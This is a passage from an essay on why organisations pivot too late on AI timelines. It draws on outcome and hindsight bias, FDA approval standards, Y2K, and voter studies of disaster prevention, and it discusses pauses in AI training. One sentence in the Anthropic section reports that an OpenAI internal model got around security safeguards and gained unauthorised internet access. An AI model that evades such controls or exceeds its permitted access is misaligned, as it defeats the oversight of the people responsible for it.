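Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 people recruited online, after registering their predictions and methods. Each person read only one version, so nobody could copy an earlier answer. When the physician made the decision, the average rating was 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure, a difference of 1.10 standard deviations. When the patient decided for himself, the difference was 0.77 standard deviations. By the rough conversion used earlier for omission bias, there is about a 78% chance that a person who read about the physician's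 success would rate the physician higher than a person who read about the failure.

These effects are larger than the average of 0.45 for omission bias, but they come from a single story, while that average covers many. Aiyer and colleagues also had no group that rated the decision without learning the outcome, so we can't tell whether success raised the ratings or failure lowered them. Participants rated the physician's decision lower after the failure than after the success, but the average rating was still on the "correct" side of zero.

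Participants in the larger sample answered very differently when asked whether outcomes should count. On a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely yes"), their average answer was between 4.1 and 4.5 in every version. Only 44 people said that outcomes should not count, and even they rated the successful decision higher, by 0.64 standard deviations, although with so few people the true figure could be from about 0.2 to 1.1. Perhaps some participants thought the question was about *possible* outcomes, which any sensible decision-maker considers. Still, many people seem to judge by results on principle, so it would be rash to assume that most already regard doing so as a mistake.

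Baron and Hershey also tested whether people judge a choice by what the rejected option would have produced. Forty students rated choices between simple gambles, such as a certain $200 or an 80 per cent chance of $300, on a scale from −30 to 30. They rated a man's choice of the certain $200 at 15.1 if he learned that the gamble would have lost, but only 9.3 if it would have won. Across all the gambles, the outcome of the rejected option moved the ratings by 5.0 points, and the outcome of the chosen option moved them by 9.9. People might therefore judge a leader who keeps the old strategy partly by what the new one would have achieved, but only if they can find that out, and they might give it less weight than the actual results.

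### How much should one outcome count?

There is a good argument for judging decisions by their results. We rarely know everything a leader knew or how carefully the leader thought, and careful thinking tends to produce better results. *Hindsight Evidence*, an essay in the Columbia Law Review, develops this argument through a court case in which a police officer shot a driver who had reached into his coat and who turned out to be unarmed. Most of the judges held that the jury should not hear that he was unarmed, because the officer could not have known it. The dissenters thought it relevant to how the driver had really moved, since an unarmed man is less likely to move as if he were drawing a gun. The essay generalises their point, arguing that if bad decisions lead to bad outcomes more often than good decisions do, a bad outcome is evidence of a bad decision.

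Baron and Hershey agree that this inference is reasonable when the judge lacks information that the decision-maker had, and they designed their experiments to rule it out. The gambles depended on a fair roulette wheel, and participants could assume that the man choosing knew nothing more than they did, but outcomes still changed their ratings. The inference is easier to justify in the heart case, because a reader might suspect that the physician had missed some sign that the patient was too weak for surgery. That could explain why Aiyer and colleagues found a smaller effect when the patient made the decision.

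Observers usually see only part of the reasoning behind a pivot, so the outcome deserves some weight. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, shows how much. Suppose 200 leaders each make one pivot. Half of them are good judges, and 40 per cent of their pivots turn out to be warranted. The other half are poor judges, and 20 per cent of their pivots turn out to be warranted.

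| | Pivot proves warranted | Pivot proves premature |
|---|---|---|
| **100 good judges** | 40 | 60 |
| **100 poor judges** | 20 | 80 |
| **Share who are good judges** | 40/60, or 67% | 60/140, or 43% |

Before the outcome, an observer who knows nothing else about a leader should estimate a 50 per cent chance that the leader is a good judge. After one premature pivot, that estimate should fall to about 43 per cent. An observer who lowers it further has, on these assumptions, overreacted to the outcome. One warranted pivot should instead raise the estimate from 50 to 67 per cent. This change is bigger because warranted pivots are rarer and poor judges seldom make them.

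A second premature pivot would lower the figure to 36 per cent only if it were a separate test of judgment. Two pivots based on the same forecast of AI progress are closer to one mistake than to two. For the same reason, a dozen organisations that trusted the same forecast don't provide a dozen independent pieces of evidence against it.

Suppose that one premature pivot lowers a critic's confidence that someone is a good judge from 50 to 20 per cent. If poor judges' pivots still prove warranted 20 per cent of the time, the critic would have to believe that good judges' pivots prove warranted 80 per cent of the time to justify this drop. Hindsight bias encourages this sort of belief. Once progress has turned out to be slow, it seems that any good judge would have known it would be. A critic who starts from that assumption will be much too harsh even if they apply Bayes' rule correctly.

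The more observers can see of a leader's reasoning, the less the outcome should count in their verdict. If they knew everything the leader knew and how the leader weighed it, they would learn nothing more about the decision from its outcome. 80,000 Hours published its reasons for focusing on AGI, so people can assess much of its judgment directly. But published reasons may leave out the ones that really mattered, and an organisation has an incentive to present its thinking at its best, so outcomes still deserve some weight.

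The calculation also gives a reason to treat the two errors differently. When the pivot threshold is low, even good judges will make many premature pivots, but they should stay only when short timelines are very unlikely, so staying should seldom prove wrong. Suppose that, across many such decisions, staying proves wrong 8 per cent of the time for good judges and 20 per cent of the time for poor ones. One such failure should lower the chance that a leader is a good judge from 50 to about 29 per cent (8/28), far more than a premature pivot does. On these numbers, the evidence would justify thinking worse of a leader who moved too late than of one who moved too early.

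### Slow progress and fast progress

Hindsight can make either choice look wrong, because the record usually contains support for both. Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, who studied the failure to anticipate Pearl Harbor: "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear." In 2025, for example, people could read both *AI 2027* and titotal's critique of its models, and whichever proves closer to the truth will later look like the obvious warning.

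A small distortion can reverse the verdict on a close decision. Suppose the threshold is again 9 per cent and hindsight doubles the odds people assign to whatever happened, as it did on average in Fischhoff's first experiment.

- A leader reasonably puts the chance of short timelines at 6 per cent and stays. Short timelines arrive, and observers now think that the chance was about 11 per cent. The leader seems to have ignored a risk that called for action.
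- Another leader reasonably puts the chance at 12 per cent and pivots. Progress is slow, and observers now think that the chance was about 6 per cent. The leader seems to have panicked.

Both leaders decided correctly. A foundation that pivoted at 20 per cent would be safer from misjudgment, because the same distortion would reduce its apparent odds to only about 11 per cent, which is still above the threshold. Hindsight bias of this size therefore cannot by itself make a clearly justified pivot look like a mistake, although outcome bias can still increase the blame.

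Hindsight bias may distort judgments of leaders who stayed with their strategy more than judgments of leaders who pivoted too early. Fischhoff found that reporting an outcome changed people's estimates of its odds more when they had thought it unlikely beforehand. If that holds for AI, the bias should be especially strong against leaders who stayed and then saw AI advance quickly, because staying was reasonable only if short timelines seemed improbable. Slow progress would surprise few people who had thought it more likely. Observers judging a premature pivot might therefore have little hindsight bias to correct, and their harshness would have to come mainly from the outcome itself.

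Hindsight also affects what people learn for the next decision. Roese and Vohs point out that it is sensible to use new knowledge to revise a current plan, but a mistake to assume that earlier decision-makers had that knowledge. A foundation surprised by fast progress should update its timelines without concluding that its old ones were careless. But if its staff come to remember having expected fast progress all along, they will see no need to find out why their forecasts were wrong. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research*, a 2025 reflection on the original experiments, warns that people who see no surprises in the past may meet many in the future.

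## Why are the costs of a late change harder to see?

A premature change of strategy leaves much more evidence than a late one, so even observers free of omission, outcome and hindsight bias would find the losses from a late change harder to see. When a foundation closes a research programme to prepare for AI that doesn't arrive, anyone can look up the announcement, the team that lost its funding and the predicted date that passed. When it keeps the old programme going too long, the loss consists of research that nobody did and people it never hired, and the foundation itself may not know who those people would have been.

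Suppose observers notice all of the cost of pivoting too early but only a tenth of the cost of pivoting too late. With the costs used earlier (*E* = 10 and *L* = 100), the two mistakes look equally bad, and the threshold for pivoting seems to be 50 per cent instead of 9. Observers who knew that most of the harm from late pivots goes unseen could correct for this on average. But they couldn't tell which leaders had pivoted late, so individual leaders' records would include premature pivots but omit most late ones.

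### Drugs approved and drugs delayed

Drug regulators often risk a similar pair of errors, and they have good data on them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a drug that has harmful side effects and doesn't work, or it can reject or delay one that works. Thalidomide showed how visible the harm from an approved drug can be. Around 1960, doctors in many countries gave it to pregnant women, and thousands of their children were born with severely malformed limbs. Such malformations were otherwise so rare that doctors could trace individual cases to the drug.

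Harm from delay is much harder to trace. Suppose a disease kills 10,000 patients a year and a new drug would reduce that to 8,000. Delaying the drug by a year leads to 2,000 more deaths, but no doctor can say which of the 10,000 dead it would have saved. Their families have no particular reason to blame the regulator, and people can detect the loss only by comparing death rates.

Some side effects are also visible only in statistics. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004 after a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks, which are so common that few patients could be sure the drug had caused theirs. Harm is easiest to see when the injury is distinctive. Approved drugs sometimes cause such injuries, but a patient who dies waiting for a drug dies of the disease they already had.

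Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, calculated how strict drug approval should be if regulators weighed the harm to patients from approving useless drugs against the harm from rejecting drugs that work. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) published the journal version under the same title, but the figures here come from the working paper. Clinical trials usually compare a new drug with a placebo or an existing treatment. A useless drug will sometimes do better by chance, and under the usual standard it has a 2.5 per cent chance of passing. For a trial of a given size, lowering that figure means rejecting more drugs that work. A larger trial reduces both errors, but it takes longer and exposes more people to a treatment that may be useless.

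In the model, *N* people have the disease and *n* people in the trial take the drug. A useless drug passes with probability α and does *c*₁ of harm to each patient. An effective drug fails with probability β, which costs each patient *c*₂. If the drug has an even chance of working, the expected cost is

½(α*Nc*₁ + *nc*₁) + ½(β*Nc*₂ + γ*nNc*₂).

The second term in each bracket is the harm caused by the trial. Participants suffer the side effects of a useless drug, and each extra participant delays an effective drug for everyone, at a rate set by γ. Montazerhodjat and Lo looked for the trial size and pass mark that minimize the total.

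They estimated *c*₂ from 2010 US data on deaths and disability, on a scale from 0 (full health) to 1 (death). They used the same method to estimate the harm from medical treatment at 0.07, and used that value as *c*₁ for every drug. The table shows some of the 25 results.

| Disease | Severity (*c*₂) | Optimal chance of approving a useless drug |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% |
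| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 14.6% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 8.1% |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% |

The usual 2.5 per cent standard was stricter than the optimum for 20 of the 25 diseases and more lenient for the other five. Montazerhodjat and Lo also calculated what sort of disease the usual standard would suit. If the trial has a 90 per cent chance of passing an effective drug, the standard suits a disease that affects about 17,500 people and has a severity of 0.02, which is milder than any of the 25.

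These optimal standards depend on some assumptions that favor leniency. The model treats losing an effective drug as harming patients by the full severity of their disease, although the drug it describes has only a small effect. That makes caution look more harmful than it is. The optimal standard would also be stricter if fewer than half of the drugs that reach such trials work.

Other arguments favour leniency. FEE, a free-market advocacy group, objects that the study treats the supply of new drugs as fixed, when expensive trials discourage companies from developing them. The patients those drugs would have helped are even harder to count than the victims of delay, because there is no drug to test. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) uses a model of companies' incentives and also concludes that the FDA should loosen its standard in one case. A company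 that has to spend some $50 million on trials has good reason not to test a drug it privately doubts.

Montazerhodjat and Lo's study shows how far a standard can be from the best one when nobody counts the harm from missed drugs. It doesn't prove that the FDA is strict because the victims of bad drugs are easier to see. If fear of visible victims had determined the standard, we would not expect it to be too lenient for diabetes and prostate cancer. The researchers suggest that trial designers instead took their conventional figures from other industries, especially manufacturing, and applied them to every disease. Counting the harm from missed drugs required national records of death and disability, and AI safety has nothing similar for research that nobody did.

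### The Year 2000 problem

The benefits of acting in time can be as hard to see as the costs of acting late. Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they could treat 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars checking and repairing their systems. On 1 January 2000 there were only minor failures, and people have argued ever since about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or the danger was exaggerated.

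The quiet night did little to settle the argument, because both sides could have predicted it. The more reliable a precaution is, the less we learn when nothing happens. Suppose someone thought the danger had a 50 per cent chance of being serious, and that if it was, repairs would prevent a disaster 90 per cent of the time. The chance of a quiet night was then 90 per cent if the danger was serious and 100 per cent if it wasn't. By Bayes' rule, the quiet night lowers the probability of a serious danger only from 50 to 47 per cent. If the repairs had been only 50 per cent reliable, it would have fallen to 33 per cent.

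Sceptics had better evidence from places that had prepared less, such as Italy and Russia, which spent relatively little and had few serious failures. Defenders of the spending reply that some of these places depended less on computers, and that those who started late could use corrected software and advice that others had paid for. They can also point to faults in systems that nobody had repaired in time. In Sheffield, a hospital program miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them wrong estimates of the risk of Down's syndrome.

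The comparison suggests that some of the spending was unnecessary, but is much weaker evidence about large banks or telephone networks, because hardly any of them went into 2000 without repairs. Both sides could therefore be partly right, since repairing the most critical systems may have been well worth the money even if checking every office computer was not.

A successful campaign to slow AI down would be harder still to assess, because it would change the arrival date that people use to judge it. If an organisation pivots because it expects powerful AI soon, and then helps to bring about a long slowdown, powerful AI will arrive late and the pivot will count as premature by the definition used here, even though it achieved its aim. The forecast for 2027 by Lifland and colleagues assumes no such slowdown. If governments impose one, the year could pass quietly without proving the forecast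 wrong, but critics might well forget that it assumed no slowdown.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first major stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment (roughly, how reliably it behaves as intended) and to protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

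He also stressed that no security incident had prompted the decision. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, contrasts this with OpenAI, which delayed training its most powerful models in September after one of its internal models got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. OpenAI could justify its lost time by pointing to that incident. If nobody steals Anthropic's next model, observers will know that the company lost six weeks but not whether the extra security helped.

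In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project modelled one benefit of a pause that holds back pretraining for six weeks while other research and development continues. Using its model of how AI speeds up AI research, the group estimates that the pause would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which it says is probably a slight underestimate.

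The delay is so short mainly because pretraining is only one source of progress. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) discusses an OpenAI proposal for limits based on how well a model predicts text after pretraining. Such limits miss advances made outside pretraining, one weakness that OpenAI's chief scientist had already acknowledged. During Anthropic's pause, researchers can still improve the later stages of training and test new methods on existing models, then apply what they have learned when pretraining starts in January.

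A measure's duration is therefore a poor guide to how much it slows AI down. Anthropic is also experimenting with a 14-day wait between training each new frontier model and using it for research on more capable ones. Lifland estimates that following this rule throughout the period of rapid AI progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The wait is only a third as long as the pause, but it applies to every new model.

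Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They attribute the modest effect to researchers continuing to work with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. They used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, so their result is not an independent check on that project.

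A much larger intervention would be a 15 per cent cap, starting in January 2027, on the share of computing power used for research on AI capabilities. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that this would delay by a year the "intelligence explosion", the very rapid progress they expect once AI improves itself.

The estimate of two to three days covers only the delay in dangerous capabilities. It leaves out any effect on security and alignment, which were Amodei's main reasons for the pause, so it does not show that the pause achieved almost nothing. Nobody will be able to check the estimate directly, because nobody can observe what would have happened if Anthropic had started in November.

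Even the six weeks are uncertain, because they depend on when Anthropic would otherwise have started. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company might have just finished pretraining other models. If so, it might have moved on to later stages of training anyway. Another commenter replied that somebody would probably blow the whistle on a fake pause. Outsiders at least have an announcement to question. If Anthropic had started on schedule, outsiders would have had no reason to ask what it had lost by not waiting.

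### When the pattern breaks down

Premature pivots also cause losses that are hard to see. A foundation that drops a ten-year research programme after four years loses whatever the other six would have produced, and nobody can list those results either. The loss may be large, because a pivot proves premature when AI takes a long time to arrive, which is also when slow research is most valuable. An observer who counts only the cancelled grants and lost jobs will therefore underestimate *E*.

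If observers missed the same fraction of both costs, their estimate of the pivot threshold would not change. The argument therefore holds only if they miss a larger *fraction* of the costs of a late change. With *E* = 10 and *L* = 100, observers who see a fifth of *E* and a tenth of *L* will think the threshold is about 17 per cent, nearly twice its true value.

The losses from a late change are probably harder to see because an abandoned programme has former staff who can describe what they were about to do, while people whom a foundation never hired usually don't know that they missed anything. In some cases, though, the losses from waiting are easy to see. An applicant whose detailed proposal was rejected has a written plan to point to, and may complain as loudly as any former employee.

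Late responses to disasters can be very visible. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, television showed people stranded for days without enough food or water, and the head of the federal emergency agency resigned within two weeks. People knew when the storm had struck and which agency was supposed to help. Failures of preparation were harder to see, since engineers took months to establish why the flood defences had failed. Voters also tend to reward spending on relief more than spending on preparation.

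An AI disaster with many survivors could similarly expose a government or company that responded slowly, but it would be less likely to draw attention to a foundation that had turned down a relevant research proposal five years earlier.

Comparisons can also show what a different decision would have caused. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, refused to approve thalidomide for sale in the United States despite repeated pressure from the company applying to sell it. President Kennedy gave her a medal in 1962, after the harm in other countries had shown what she had helped to prevent. If every country had refused the drug, she might have been remembered, if at all, as an official who held up a useful sedative. Such comparisons may help with AI accidents that affect one company or country, but not with a catastrophe that affects everyone.

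If a late change led to human extinction, nobody would be left to judge it. In an example with 100 equally likely futures, 80 have long timelines and 20 have short ones, and nobody survives in 10 of the 20. People survive in the other 90 futures, and in 80 of those, or 89 per cent, an early pivot looks premature, although the chance of long timelines was only 80 per cent. That distortion is modest, but the missing futures are the ones in which moving too late did the most harm.

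Fear of blame also cannot deter leaders from changing strategy too late if the result is human extinction, because nobody would survive to blame them. They still have their own lives to protect, but one organisation's pivot may change the chance of extinction only very slightly. They are far more likely to face criticism for moving too early.

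## When does accountability lead people to wait?

Leaders who expect critics to punish a premature pivot more than a late one have a personal reason to wait, even if they judge the risks correctly. A leader who cared only about avoiding blame would weigh the blame expected for pivoting too early, *E*′, and too late, *L*′, instead of the actual harms, *E* and *L*. The pivot threshold would then be *E*′ / (*E*′ + *L*′).

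Suppose critics notice the full loss from a premature pivot but only a fifth of the loss from a late one. With *E* = 10 and *L* = 100, the leader expects blame of 10 for pivoting needlessly and 20 for failing to pivot in time. This raises the threshold for pivoting from 0.09 to 10/30, or about 0.33. At *p* = 0.2, the expected blame is 0.8 × 10 = 8 from pivoting and 0.2 × 20 = 4 from staying, so the leader waits, even though pivoting has the lower expected loss.

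Few leaders care only about blame. Suppose a unit of blame matters *k* times as much to the leader as a unit of real loss. The two errors now count as losses of 10 + 10*k* and 100 + 20*k*, and the threshold is (10 + 10*k*) / (110 + 30*k*). At *p* = 0.2, the leader still pivots unless *k* is more than 3. Blame can change closer decisions much more easily. If *L* is 50 and the blame for a late pivot is 10, the leader waits at the same *p* whenever *k* is above one third.

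We can treat *k* as the strength of *outcome accountability*, or having to answer for results. Raising it makes leaders wait longer only if *E*′/*L*′ is greater than *E*/*L*, as it is here (1/2 against 1/10). If critics blamed the two errors in proportion to the harm they did, stronger accountability would not change the threshold. If critics blamed lateness disproportionately, it would make leaders move sooner.

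Henry Miller, who worked at the FDA from 1979 to 1994, describes an official who seems to have delayed a drug's approval to avoid blame. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction of New Drugs*, a page critical of the agency, quotes his account. In the early 1980s, Miller's team was ready to recommend approval of a new form of insulin after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. His supervisor agreed that the drug was safe and effective but refused to sign. If anything went wrong, the supervisor said, "think how bad it will look that we approved the drug so quickly". This is Miller's recollection of a colleague he disagreed with, but if it is accurate, the supervisor judged the risk as Miller did and refused only because of the expected blame.

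### Drugs on and off the market

Tetlock and Boettger (1994) studied this sort of caution in *Accountability amplifies the status quo effect when change creates victims*. Participants judged whether a drug was acceptable for the US market. The experiment varied the drug's risk of side effects, its benefits, whether it was already on sale, and whether participants felt accountable for their decisions.

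Participants accepted a drug more readily when its benefits were larger and its risks smaller, as they should. But they were especially unwilling to accept risk when the drug was not yet on sale and they felt accountable. Accountable participants who faced a new drug with moderate or high risks were also especially likely to put off the decision or pass it to someone else, although the drug would have saved many more people than it killed.

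These participants also thought about the problem in more complex ways, seeing several sides of it and relating them to one another, so they were not being lazy. Accountability can evidently make people think harder while making them less likely to decide. A foundation in the same position might continue its old strategy while it commissions a second review, consults more experts and refers the matter to its board, all of which would look diligent to anyone reading its files.

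Tetlock and Boettger explain the results by loss aversion, which means minding a loss more than we value an equal gain, and by a wish to avoid blame from an identifiable group that would lose from the change. They think these two tendencies reinforce each other. If they are right, accountability should delay a pivot that closes an existing programme more than one that pays for new work with new money, because only the closure takes something away from people who can then complain about it.

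They hesitate to call the caution a bias, since a choice that looks irrational within one ethical or political framework can look reasonable within another. Miller's supervisor may have acted rationally for the sake of his own career, but the patients who needed insulin had different interests. The disagreement is about whose interests the decision should have served.

### Waiting without a biased judge

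In the cases so far, the leader waits because critics overlook some of the harm or focus on some victims more than others. Two models from political economy show that leaders can have reason to neglect prevention even when the people judging them make no mistakes.

*Hoping for the best, unprepared for the worst* (Fox and Van Weelden, 2015) models a policymaker who works for a "principal", such as an electorate or a board. The principal can't see how able the policymaker is or whether they have acted to prevent a crisis. It sees only how things turn out, infers the policymaker's ability from that, and decides whether to keep them. In the model, a policymaker who wants to stay in office neglects prevention if the crisis is rare enough, even when it would be catastrophic, and works instead on whatever makes things go well when there is no crisis.

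A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. A charity's director can spend the year either preparing for a crisis or improving current programmes. Half of all directors are able. If they choose the programmes, able directors get strong results 80 per cent of the time and the others 60 per cent. Preparing takes time from this work, which lowers both figures by 20 percentage points, but it removes the risk of a disaster, which is otherwise 4 per cent under an able director and 6 per cent under the others. Strong results are worth 10 to the charity. A disaster wipes out any strong results and does harm worth 1,000.

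The board expects directors to work on current programmes. Using Bayes' rule, it puts the chance that a director is able at 58 per cent after a year of strong results, 34 per cent after weak results and 40 per cent after a disaster. A replacement has a 50 per cent chance of being able, so the board sensibly keeps directors with strong results and dismisses the rest.

| | Prepare for the crisis | Improve current programmes |
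|---|---|---|
| **Chance that the director keeps the job** | 50% | 67% |
| **Chance of a disaster** | 0% | 5% |
| **Average value to the charity** | 5 | −43 |

Preparing for the crisis is far better for the charity but worse for the director. Even if the board trusted the director to prepare, the director would still gain by quietly neglecting the crisis. The board would then put the chance that a director is able at 60 per cent after strong results and 40 per cent after weak ones, so it would keep and dismiss the same people as before.

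With these figures, preparing is best for the charity once the risk of disaster exceeds about 0.2 per cent, but best for the director's career only above about 29 per cent. The gap is so wide because the director can lose only one job, however bad the disaster is.

The board in this example would benefit greatly from seeing how its director spends the year, since it could then insist on preparation. In *Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019), voters instead cannot see the politician's motive. They are certain that incumbents spend less on preventing disasters than is good for voters, yet they re-elect those incumbents at very high rates and would punish one who spent more. Gailmard and Patty show that fully rational voters can behave this way.

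Suppose that of 100 mayors, 80 want to serve the public and 20 want to profit from building contracts. Everyone agrees that the towns need better flood defences. Ten of the profiteers spend heavily on defences because they value the contracts more than another term. The other ten spend little, and so do the 80 public-spirited mayors, who expect to lose the next election if they spend heavily and think they can do more good by staying in office.

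Voters then have good reason to distrust heavy spenders, since all ten are profiteers. Of the 90 mayors who spend little, 80 are public-spirited. That is 89 per cent, compared with an 80 per cent chance that a newcomer would be public-spirited, so voters re-elect the 90 and remove the ten. No public-spirited mayor builds the defences, because one who did would look like a profiteer and lose.

Voters' suspicion of heavy spending is partly self-fulfilling, because it discourages public-spirited mayors from spending heavily. If voters expected those mayors to spend heavily too, heavy spending would no longer be a sign of profiteering, but no single mayor can change what voters expect.

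In both examples, the people judging the leader interpret the evidence correctly, so warning them about omission bias or hindsight bias would change nothing. The models show only that prevention can fail in this way, not how often it does or how much of the neglect of real disasters comes from hidden effort or suspect motives.

### Losing approval by succeeding

A leader who acts openly and has good motives can still lose support because a precaution worked. When little went wrong on 1 January 2000, people had a small but real reason to think that the Year 2000 problem had been less serious than they feared. *A Model of Crisis Management* (Li and Zhou, 2020) describes a government that knows a threat is severe and a citizen who is unsure and does not trust the government's information. The citizen sees what the government does and what happens, updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule, and approves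 of whichever policy now looks best.

If *q*ₕ and *q*ₗ are the chances that heavy and light intervention avert a severe crisis, and *c* is the extra cost of heavy intervention as a fraction of the harm from the crisis, the citizen favours heavy intervention when the probability of a severe threat is at least

*c* / (*q*ₕ − *q*ₗ).

Suppose heavy intervention works 90 per cent of the time against a serious threat, light intervention works 20 per cent of the time, and *c* is 0.2. The threshold for supporting heavy intervention is 0.2/0.7, or 28.6 per cent. A citizen who puts the probability of a serious threat at 30 per cent supports heavy intervention beforehand. If it succeeds, the probability falls to 27.8 per cent, which is below the threshold, and the citizen now thinks the government overreacted.

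If the government intervenes heavily, it therefore has a 90 per cent chance of averting the crisis and losing the citizen's approval. It wins approval only in the other 10 per cent of cases, when the intervention fails and the disaster proves that the threat was real. Light intervention has a 20 per cent chance of winning approval, because it sometimes succeeds by luck and the threat then looks mild. A government that wants only approval will choose light intervention, knowing that it will probably fail.

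This depends on lukewarm initial support. A citizen who started at 40 per cent would fall only to 37.5 per cent after a success and would still approve. Li and Zhou also assume that citizens judge a policy by what they believe afterwards rather than by whether it was reasonable when the government chose it. They report similar results from another version in which citizens judge the policymaker's underlying qualities.

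Li and Zhou compare three American presidents to argue that leaders have reason to fear looking foolish. Gerald Ford was widely criticised and ridiculed in 1976 for a heavily publicised effort against a new flu that turned out less deadly than expected. Woodrow Wilson and Dwight Eisenhower escaped blame for their poor responses to the pandemics of 1918 and 1957. Three cases can't show much on their own, especially since expectations of government changed so much over those six decades. Studies of elections offer far more data.

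### Do voters reward prevention?

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, combined records of federal spending, disaster damage and votes in the 3,141 U.S. counties, leaving out Alaska's. They covered the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 and counted spending in the three years before each one. To separate the effect of spending from other differences, they compared each county with itself over time and allowed for national swings. They distinguished relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood control.

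Raising disaster relief spending from $1 to $10 per person in a county added about 0.8 percentage points to the vote share of the president's party, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes. Politicians seem to have spent accordingly. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

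Healy and Malhotra then estimated what voters were losing. A 1 per cent increase in preparedness spending over two four-year election cycles was associated with 0.105 per cent less damage in the next cycle. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so the saving was about $49.4 million. The extra spending was $6.7 million, so each dollar saved about $7.37. Because defences last beyond one cycle, Healy and Malhotra put the total saving at about $15 per dollar, assuming a 4 per cent interest rate and that defences lose 6 per cent of their value each year.

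The $15 estimate is rough. Even if all the other assumptions hold, the standard error reported for the 0.105 per cent figure implies a 95 per cent range of about $3 to $27 saved per dollar spent. The $15 is also an average over past projects, so if governments tend to start with the most urgent ones, the next dollar would save less. Still, even $3 would be a good return, and voters gave presidents no visible encouragement to pursue it.

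It is less clear why voters responded so differently. Healy and Malhotra found that voters did not reward preparedness projects even when they started and finished within a single term, which counts against the obvious explanation that the benefits arrive after the president has left office. Nor did voters reward larger projects, which should have been easier to notice. The clearest pattern was within relief spending, where voters rewarded payments to individuals but not collective relief, such as money for clearing debris. Only 0.4 per cent of preparedness spending went to individuals, too little to tell whether voters would have rewarded more of it. Some of the apparent indifference to prevention may therefore be a preference for direct payments over public goods.

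A more recent study, *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024), seems to contradict the conclusion that voters care only about relief. It surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. In 2021, 69 per cent wanted the government to prioritise prevention over relief, and only 20 per cent wanted the reverse. Majorities of Republicans and of people with little trust in government also put prevention first. The preference persisted when respondents were given arguments for relief, and it was still strong in 2023, when Covid-19 was less on people's minds.

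Gilens and colleagues also asked participants how likely they would be to re-elect an imaginary governor. Some governors had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or relief, while others had declined to. Spending more on prevention improved a governor's chances 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. The share of participants who said they would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points for prevention and by 1.5 for relief.

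People can approve of prevention in a survey without having to pay for it, so Gilens and colleagues looked at real votes. They found 11 referendums on disaster prevention that state legislatures had placed on general election ballots between 1990 and 2022. Voters approved 82 per cent of them, compared with 75 per cent of all referendums put to voters this way over a similar period. With only 11 cases, the difference is about one referendum, but it does suggest that voters will pay for prevention when asked directly.

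Both studies discuss one of these measures, a 2006 proposal to borrow $4.1 billion for flood control in California, which passed with 64 per cent of the vote. Gilens and colleagues take the result to show that people act on what they tell pollsters, because 60 per cent of likely voters with an opinion had said they would support it. Healy and Malhotra point out that experts had warned about the danger for some time and that large-scale action came only after Hurricane Katrina. We can't tell from one referendum, held a year after Katrina, whether voters had supported flood control all along or needed the reminder.

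Both studies could be right, because Healy and Malhotra measured whether presidents gained votes from prevention, while Gilens and colleagues measured whether people wanted it. Someone can favour flood defences without knowing that the government has built any, or which politician paid for them. This lack of knowledge was not a problem in the survey, because participants were told exactly what each governor had done.

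A difference in publicity could easily reverse the survey result. Even if an informed voter rewards prevention 3.3 times as much as relief, relief would still win more votes if more than 3.3 times as many people heard about it, for example 50 per cent of voters compared with 10 per cent for prevention. Such a gap seems plausible, since relief follows an event that is already in the news and often arrives as a payment with the government's name on it.

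Publicity may lead voters to reward spending on disaster preparedness. In the late 1990s, a federal programme called Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million for preparedness and involved local businesses and community leaders in the work. Between the elections of 1996 and 2000, the change in vote share for the Democrats, who held the presidency, was 1.9 percentage points more favourable in participating counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra consider this only suggestive, because the chosen communities may have differed in other ways.

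Politicians may also misread the public. Gilens and colleagues cite research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, who found that state legislators wrongly believed their constituents cared more about disaster relief than about prevention. *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a 2035 Initiative policy brief based on that research, argues that legislators could improve their chances of re-election by acting on voters' support for prevention. A legislator who expects no reward for a new flood wall has little reason to publicise it. Voters then never hear of it and never reward it, so the legislator goes on believing that they care more about relief.

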